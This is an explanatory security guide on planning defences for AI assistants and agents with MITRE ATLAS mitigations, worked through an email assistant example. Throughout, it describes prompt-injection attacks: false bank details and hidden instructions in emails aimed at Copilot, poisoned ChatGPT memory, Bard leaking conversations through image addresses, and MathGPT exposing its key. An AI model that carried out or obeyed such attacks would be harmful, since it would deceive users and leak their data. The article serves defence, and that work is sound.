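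Checksums don't help if the data is already poisoned when the publisher collects it. Carlini and colleagues also describe an attacker who edits Wikipedia minutes before a scheduled snapshot. Moderators may soon undo the edit, but the snapshot still contains it. The researchers suggest taking snapshots of articles in random order, or delaying the snapshots so that they can include moderators' corrections.

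### Guardrails, guidelines and alignment

Three mitigations can help stop a bank's chatbot from giving one customer's address to another. Guidelines (M0021) are instructions in the prompt, such as a sentence that forbids the model to disclose personal data. Alignment (M0022) is training that makes the model likely to withhold the address even without that sentence. Guardrails (M0020) are controls outside the model, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing an address.

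The bank can change a guideline in minutes, but it can change the model's alignment only if it can train the model. MITRE warns that fine-tuning a model for another purpose can remove its existing alignment, so a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own documents should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

Guidelines and alignment both depend on the model behaving as intended, but some guardrails do not. If software outside a chatbot lets it retrieve only the records of the customer who has logged in, it can't retrieve another customer's address, however the request is worded. Other guardrails use an AI classifier to decide whether a message looks malicious, and the classifier can make mistakes. MITRE puts permission checks and classifiers in the same entry, so a buyer who is told only that a product has guardrails can't tell how much protection they provide.

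All three entries link to prompt injection and to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attackers could get past all 12 defences they tested, including prompt-based and training-based ones, with success rates above 90% against most. They tested each defence separately and assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, so several defences together may do better against a less determined attacker. MITRE recommends using the three together, but a team that gives a model access to tools should still assume that someone will eventually deceive the model.

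### Limits on what an agent can do

Suppose an agent can make payments of up to $100,000 and a particular attack deceives it 90% of the time. The expected loss is up to $90,000 per attempt. A filter that halves the attack's success rate reduces that to $45,000. If the payment system rejects anything above $500, the expected loss is at most $450, even though the model is as easy to deceive as before. The attacker can try again, so the system also needs a daily limit.

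Most of the agent entries work like this payment limit. Software or a person outside the model enforces the restriction, so persuading the model does not remove it. MITRE links 12 mitigations to the misuse of an agent's tools, including all of the following except memory hardening.

| Control | What it restricts | What a deceived agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions (M0026–M0028) | The tools and data available | Misuse anything it has permission to use |
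| Human approval (M0029) | Actions without a person's consent | Anything a person approves by mistake |
| Tool restriction (M0030) | Tool use after reading untrusted data | Give the user false information |
| Memory hardening (M0031) | What the agent stores for later | Cause harm in the current session |
| Segmentation (M0032) | What each component can reach | Cause harm inside its own boundary |
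| Validation (M0033) | Data passing between components | Send harmful data that satisfies the rules |
| Logging (M0024) | Nothing directly | Anything, but with a record |

These limits matter most for agents that work unattended. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports on MITRE's analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight.

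MITRE covers agent permissions in three entries. An agent that serves several users or has elevated rights should have only the access its task requires (M0026). An agent that acts for one person should never have more access than that person (M0027). A tool that several agents share should apply the permissions of the agent calling it (M0028).

Limiting an agent to its user's permissions is not always enough. In 2025 Cato Networks showed how an outsider could put malicious instructions in a support ticket. When an employee used an agent to process the ticket, it could follow those instructions with internal access. An agent with only the employee's permissions would still be dangerous, because the employee can see data that the outsider can't. Giving the agent access only to the ticket it is working on would limit the damage much more.

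Human approval takes the most staff time of these controls. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, approvals take 100 minutes a day. If only the riskiest 5% need approval, they take five minutes. MITRE advises matching the amount of oversight to the possible consequences, with little oversight for minor repetitive tasks and several approvers for the most serious ones.

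Approval also takes attention. If one action in 10,000 is malicious, a person who checks all 200 actions a day will see a malicious one about every 50 days, and after approving thousands of harmless ones may be clicking "approve" without reading. If the malicious action is among the riskiest 5%, a person who checks only those will see about 500 requests in the same period and is more likely to notice it. The approver also needs to see the actual recipient, amount or command, because a manipulated model may write a misleading summary. MITRE allows a separate audit agent to help but wants a person to make the final decision.

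A team can reduce the number of approvals by restricting tools only after the agent has read untrusted data, such as a web page or a message from a stranger. The agent might then be unable to send anything, or need the user's confirmation first. In 2024 the security blog Embrace the Red showed that such a restriction in Google Gemini failed because it covered only the conversation turn in which the untrusted data arrived. The restriction should last as long as the data can influence the agent, which may be almost all the time for an agent that browses the web all day.

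Untrusted data can outlast a conversation if the agent saves it. Embrace the Red hid instructions in a shared Google document, and when a ChatGPT user referred to the document, ChatGPT saved false facts to its memory for later conversations. A system with memory hardening records where each memory came from and keeps earlier versions, so that someone can find the false entries and restore a clean copy. MITRE links memory hardening to poisoned memories but not to poisoned long-running conversations, for which the only linked mitigation is AI Red Team.

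Segmentation isolates a compromised component from the rest of the system. MathGPT, a public website, used the language model GPT-3 to turn maths questions into Python code, which it then ran. In January 2023 a researcher got it to run code that exposed the site's secret GPT-3 key, and carried out a denial-of-service attack. If the site had run the code in a sandbox without the key, the code could not have exposed it. A limit on running time and memory could have contained the denial of service. The site's operators responded by filtering certain prompts and replacing the key, so protection against further attacks depended on the filter.

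Validation checks the data that passes between an agent and its tools, and MITRE says the check should take place outside the agent. Its value depends on how precise the rules are. In 2023 Embrace the Red got Google's chatbot Bard to include a user's conversation in the web address of an image. When Bard displayed the image, it sent the conversation to a script that the researcher controlled. Google restricted where images could come from, but allowed a Google-owned domain where anyone could host a script. Google has since fixed the problem.

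Some evidence supports MITRE's claim that logging deters attackers. Before using the models, the criminals in the Sysdig case checked whether their victims' cloud service was recording prompts. A team should therefore make sure that an agent's credentials cannot be used to turn off logging.

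## Planning security with the catalogue, and what it leaves out

Knowing what each control does still leaves a team to choose among 37 of them. Planning with ATLAS takes six steps:

1. Describe the system, including its users, data, tools and outside connections.
2. Select the techniques that could work against it.
3. Rank them by maturity and by the harm they could do.
4. Collect the mitigations that MITRE links to them.
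5. Give each chosen control an owner.
6. Have a red team attack the result.

### Describing an email assistant and its attackers

A company's finance staff might use an email assistant. Software indexes every email they receive. When someone asks a question, the assistant searches the index, adds the best matches to the model's prompt and writes an answer with citations. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant can also send emails.

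MITRE's AI Red Team entry (M0035) has a useful checklist for the description. It includes sensitive data, connected resources, human decision points and trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. Applying the checklist here shows that anyone who knows a staff member's address can add text to the index. It also brings in the clerk who pays suppliers, whom a diagram of the software alone would omit.

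The team then looks for a case study of a similar system. In CS0026, an exercise from August 2024, the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers sent an email containing false bank details for a supplier, worded so that a search for the real details would find it. The email also contained hidden instructions for Copilot to rely on that email alone and cite it. Copilot indexed emails even if nobody opened them, so the recipient did not have to click on anything. A user who asked for the supplier's bank details could get the attacker's account number with a convincing citation. Microsoft said it was investigating and improving its protections.

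MITRE breaks the exercise into 14 steps. The last column counts the mitigations linked directly to each technique or sub-technique.

| Step | Technique | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that Copilot indexes all incoming email | T0064 | 1 |
| Use Copilot to develop the attack | T0047 | 1 |
| Find the markers that separate parts of its prompt | T0069.000 | 3 |
| Find the names of its functions | T0069.001 | 2 |
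| Write text that the right search will retrieve | T0066 | 1 |
| Write the malicious instructions | T0065 | 0 |
| Email them to the victim | T0093 | 0 |
| Hide them from the recipient | T0068 | 2 |
| Get the email into the index | T0070 | 2 |
| Make it look like an extract from a real document | T0071 | 1 |
| Get the model to follow the instructions | T0051.001 | 3 |
| Misuse the search tool | T0053 | 12 |
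| Manipulate the citation | T0067.000 | 0 |
| Cause a payment to the wrong account | T0048.000 | 0 |

A case study covers only one attack, so the team also has to consider what else its assistant can do. Because the assistant sends emails, an attacker could use it to send out private data (T0086). If it displays images or links, an attacker could hide data in their web addresses (T0077), as happened with Bard. Neither technique is a step in CS0026. To find more techniques to consider, the team can filter the catalogue by platform, since MITRE labels each as relevant to enterprise systems or to predictive, generative or agentic AI.

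### Ranking the techniques

Maturity rates only the evidence for an attack, so the team also has to judge how likely the attack is against this particular company and how much harm it would do.

Suppose an attacker could use one technique to send an €80,000 payment to a criminal, and another to cause an outage of the assistant that costs €500. The payment attack deserves attention first unless the outage is more than 160 times as likely. A ranking by maturity alone could put the outage first because someone has already caused one elsewhere.

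For this company, the false payment and the leak of private email rank highest. The team should rank these outcomes together with the steps that lead to them. For example, finding the names of Copilot's functions does little harm by itself, but it helps the attacker write better instructions.

### Reading the links

Indirect prompt injection (T0051.001), which plants instructions in content that the model retrieves, has three linked mitigations: logging, validation and red teaming. Its parent, prompt injection (T0051), has those three and four more: access control, guardrails, guidelines and alignment. A planner who opens only the indirect injection record will miss those four, although guardrails, guidelines and alignment clearly apply to planted emails. Access control is less relevant because the attacker never logs in to the assistant.

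Counting parent techniques and the two additions, the team collects 15 of the 37 mitigations. Misuse of tools (T0053) alone has 12, while exfiltration through tools (T0086) has eight, all of them among those 12. That looks like thorough protection, but many of the 12 would not have stopped Zenity:

- **Six restrict what an agent can do.** The three permission entries, human approval, tool restriction and segmentation would probably have made no difference. The user wanted Copilot to search the mailbox, and Copilot was allowed to do so.
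- **Four depend on recognising the attack.** Guardrails, guidelines, alignment and validation might have worked, if the model or a filter had identified the instructions as malicious.
- **Two help afterwards.** Logs could show who else received the false details, and a red team could find the weakness before an attacker did.

The restrictions matter more for the company's own assistant, because it can send emails. In the payment attack, though, the agent only has to give a false answer, and a person then moves the money.

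The most useful measure against that is to check sensitive requests through an independent channel, such as a known call-back number. MITRE recommends this in the User Training entry (M0018), but only for phishing with deepfakes. It does not link User Training to any step of CS0026, so a planner who only follows the links will miss the advice.

### Which controls to choose first

The team should start with controls that work even when the model has been fooled.

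| Order | Control | ATLAS entry | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the supplier before paying a new account | User Training (M0018) | Finance manager |
| 2 | Block account numbers that are not in the supplier register | Guardrails (M0020) | Assistant's engineers |
| 3 | Ask the user to confirm outgoing emails once the assistant has read outside mail | Tool restriction (M0030) | Assistant's engineers |
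| 4 | Give the assistant no more access than its user | Single-user permissions (M0027) | IT administrators |
| 5 | Record retrieved emails, answers and tool calls | Logging (M0024) | Security team |

The call comes first because it can stop the payment even if both the assistant and the clerk believe the email. If 20 suppliers change their bank details each month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take three hours and 20 minutes a month. Checking 1,000 answers a month for one minute each would take almost 17 hours. The clerk must take the phone number from an existing record, because the attacker could put a false number in the email.

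The register check is an ordinary software rule that compares account numbers in an answer with a list of verified ones, so it doesn't have to judge whether an email is malicious. Engineers need to allow for spaces and unusual formatting that might hide a number from the rule. A check that compares the answer only with the retrieved email would be useless, because the two would match.

The third and fourth controls limit leaks. The third asks for confirmation, so the user can stop an email to a stranger, and the fourth keeps other people's mailboxes out of reach. Guidelines and classifiers are still worth adding, since they take little effort and may stop careless attacks.

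Three techniques that matter here have no linked mitigation, so the team has to design its own measures:

- **Delivery by email (T0093).** The company could leave outside emails out of the index, but then the assistant couldn't answer questions about invoices. A compromise is to index them with a label that software applies and the sender cannot change.
- **Manipulated citations (T0067).** Software can build each citation from the search records, showing the sender and date, instead of letting the model write it.
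- **Leaks through displayed content (T0077).** The assistant can refuse to load images from outside the company and show the full address of every link.

### Assigning owners

The lifecycle phases, which are meant to help divide the work, don't help much here. MITRE lists Deployment for 13 of the 15 mitigations, and as the only phase for five of them. A team that assigned owners by phase alone would give almost everything to whoever launches the assistant.

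Many of these controls also need attention after launch. Single-user permissions are one of the five, yet MITRE's description includes removing the agent's access once nobody needs it. The team should name one person to build each control and, if necessary, another to keep it working. An engineer writes the rule for the register check, for example, but someone in finance has to keep the list accurate.

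If the company buys the assistant, its supplier will control some of the work, including the model's alignment. The contract or security plan should state which controls the supplier provides and which the company must set up itself.

### Testing with a red team

MITRE divides a red team exercise into three phases.

**Plan and scope.** The team agrees which accounts and data the testers may use, when they must stop, and what counts as success. For the email assistant, the testers play an outsider who can send emails but has no account. MITRE asks for measurements of both the AI's task and the wider operation. For the task, the team could measure how often the assistant gives a false account number, and for the operation, how often the clerk would pay into it. The testers should use dummy payments.

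MITRE links AI Red Team to only four of the 14 steps in CS0026, and the manipulated citation is not among them. Testers should therefore follow the whole attack path rather than test only the linked steps. MITRE itself asks them, in its description of the mitigation, to consider the complete system, including the people who work with it.

**Execute.** People design attacks for this particular assistant, and automated tools produce variations on them. The testers record what each control did, including when it worked. Afterwards they must remove the planted emails from the index as well as the mailboxes, or the assistant could give an employee false bank details weeks later.

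**Assess, report and improve.** The team assigns each weakness to an owner and tests again after the repair. It can add successful attacks to a set of tests that it repeats whenever the supplier changes the model.

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and an adaptive attacker may do better.

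### How much of ATLAS has a mitigation

The following figures come from counting the links in the July 2026 file and are not MITRE's own. A technique counts as having a mitigation if it or any of its sub-techniques has one.

| Top-level techniques | Number |
|---|---|
| At least one mitigation besides logging and red teaming | 70 |
| Only logging or red teaming | 3 |
| No mitigation | 28 |
| Total | 101 |

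The second row covers three techniques: using an AI-enabled product (T0047), changing an agent's configuration (T0081) and relaying an attacker's commands through an AI service (T0114).

This way of counting is generous. External harms (T0048) counts as having a mitigation because MITRE links three measures to one of its sub-techniques, the theft of intellectual property. Financial harm, the sub-technique at the end of case study CS0026, has no linked measures.

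The catalogue covers some tactics better than others. All nine techniques under Impact have a mitigation, but eight of the 15 under Defense Evasion do not. Those eight include manipulated citations, impersonation, model files corrupted to get past scanners, and changes to a user's chat history that hide an attack. Five of the ten techniques under Resource Development also have none. These gaps matter less because much of that work, such as writing a malicious prompt, happens on the attacker's own computer, where no company can stop it.

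### Filling the gaps from other lists

Ordinary security measures cover some of the 28. *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report on securing AI systems (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), marks five of them as techniques that ATLAS shares with ATT&CK. ATT&CK recommends measures such as software updates and network segmentation against exploiting a public-facing application (T0049), and measures such as encryption and tighter file permissions for unsecured credentials (T0055). Two more techniques involve collecting data from local computers and shared repositories, where access limits and monitoring help. The fifth is developing attack tools, which the attacker again does in private.

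Ordinary measures help less with attacks that misuse a feature that is working as designed. Updating the email assistant won't correct a manipulated citation if the model is designed to write its own citations.

SAFE-AI also turns threats into requirements that an auditor can check. It links ATLAS techniques to 100 controls from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that US federal agencies use to secure their systems. Kressel and colleagues divide each system into its environment, AI platform, models and data, and list controls separately for each part. They describe the risk that remains and provide questions for assessors to ask the system's owners.

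For faulty login and permission settings, which they connect to unsecured credentials, the controls include AC-03, which covers enforcing access rules. An assessor can ask to see the assistant's access rules and try to break them. For prompt attacks, they recommend SI-10, which covers checking inputs, but warn that unknown flaws may remain even after careful checks. They add that a company using an outside AI service may share responsibility for a control with the provider, and must document who does what.

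SAFE-AI covers some matters that the ATLAS mitigations omit, including backups of models and data. Kressel and colleagues cite an ATT&CK technique for backups because ATLAS has no suitable one. SAFE-AI also covers accidents, which they say can have similar consequences to attacks. For example, the email assistant might confuse two suppliers without any attacker involved, and a phone call before payment would catch that too.

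But SAFE-AI is out of date. It appeared in April 2025, and 51 of the 101 techniques in the July 2026 file have higher numbers than any in its map of ATLAS, so the map lacks them. They include all three techniques for which the email team had to design its own measures. SAFE-AI's groupings can also mislead. The entry connected to public-facing applications lists penetration testing and remote access controls, but SI-02, on fixing software flaws, is listed under other threats instead.

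NIST is developing more specific guidance in the form of control overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance, adapted from a general baseline. The project covers five uses, including generative assistants, single agents and groups of agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) explains that NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name in October 2026 to comply with an executive order.

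The newest overlay text on that page, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (January 2026), is still an outline and concerns predictive AI. It assumes that an organisation already has the SP 800-53B controls for moderate-impact systems, so a small company without them would have a lot to do before the overlay became useful. NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. For now, a team with an email assistant has to do most of the mapping itself.

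### Objections to planning this way

MITRE doesn't rank the mitigations or give their costs and measured effects. No single ranking would suit every company, since calling suppliers takes little work for a company with 20 changes a month and a lot for one with 20,000. The lack of evidence is harder to justify, because MITRE already rates the evidence for attacks and could record tests of defences in the same way, along with the system and the attacker involved. Until it does, teams have to measure the effects themselves.

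Another complaint is that many entries are too short to act on. In the July 2026 file, Verify AI Artifacts has a one-sentence description about checking checksums. MITRE doesn't say where to keep the expected values or what should happen when a check fails. The entries on guardrails, memory hardening and red teaming are much longer, but they also lack settings and pass marks. Detailed settings would go out of date quickly and differ between products, so it makes sense for each team to write its own acceptance test.

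A test for tool restriction might read: "After the assistant has read an outside email, it cannot send a message, even in later turns of the conversation, until the user confirms the recipient and text." A tester can check that in an afternoon, whereas "We have implemented M0030" is too vague to check.

The most serious risk is that a team will mistake high coverage for security. Ten of the 14 steps in CS0026 have at least one mitigation, so a team that implemented them all could report 71% coverage. The attack could still succeed, because none of those mitigations includes the phone call that would stop the payment. A team can avoid this mistake by asking, for each attack path, which control would stop the attack if the model treated everything the attacker wrote as true. If there isn't one, adding mitigations elsewhere won't help.

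Comparisons with other frameworks need similar care. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares several lists and marks content safety as "No" for ATLAS and "Yes" for Cisco's own framework. Cisco has an interest in the result, and the "No" oversimplifies the current mitigations, since the guardrails entry in the July 2026 file includes filtering harmful content from prompts and answers. But ATLAS is organised around attacks, so a company mainly worried about harmful answers to ordinary users will need another list as well.

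There is little public evidence that organisations use the mitigations to plan their security. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for helping to develop ATLAS, which shows that the companies are interested but doesn't show that they use the mitigations to choose their defences. SAFE-AI is a documented use of the ATLAS techniques, but Kressel and colleagues take their controls from NIST's catalogue. A company could provide better evidence by publishing its plan, the controls it chose and the results of attacks before and after it adopted them.
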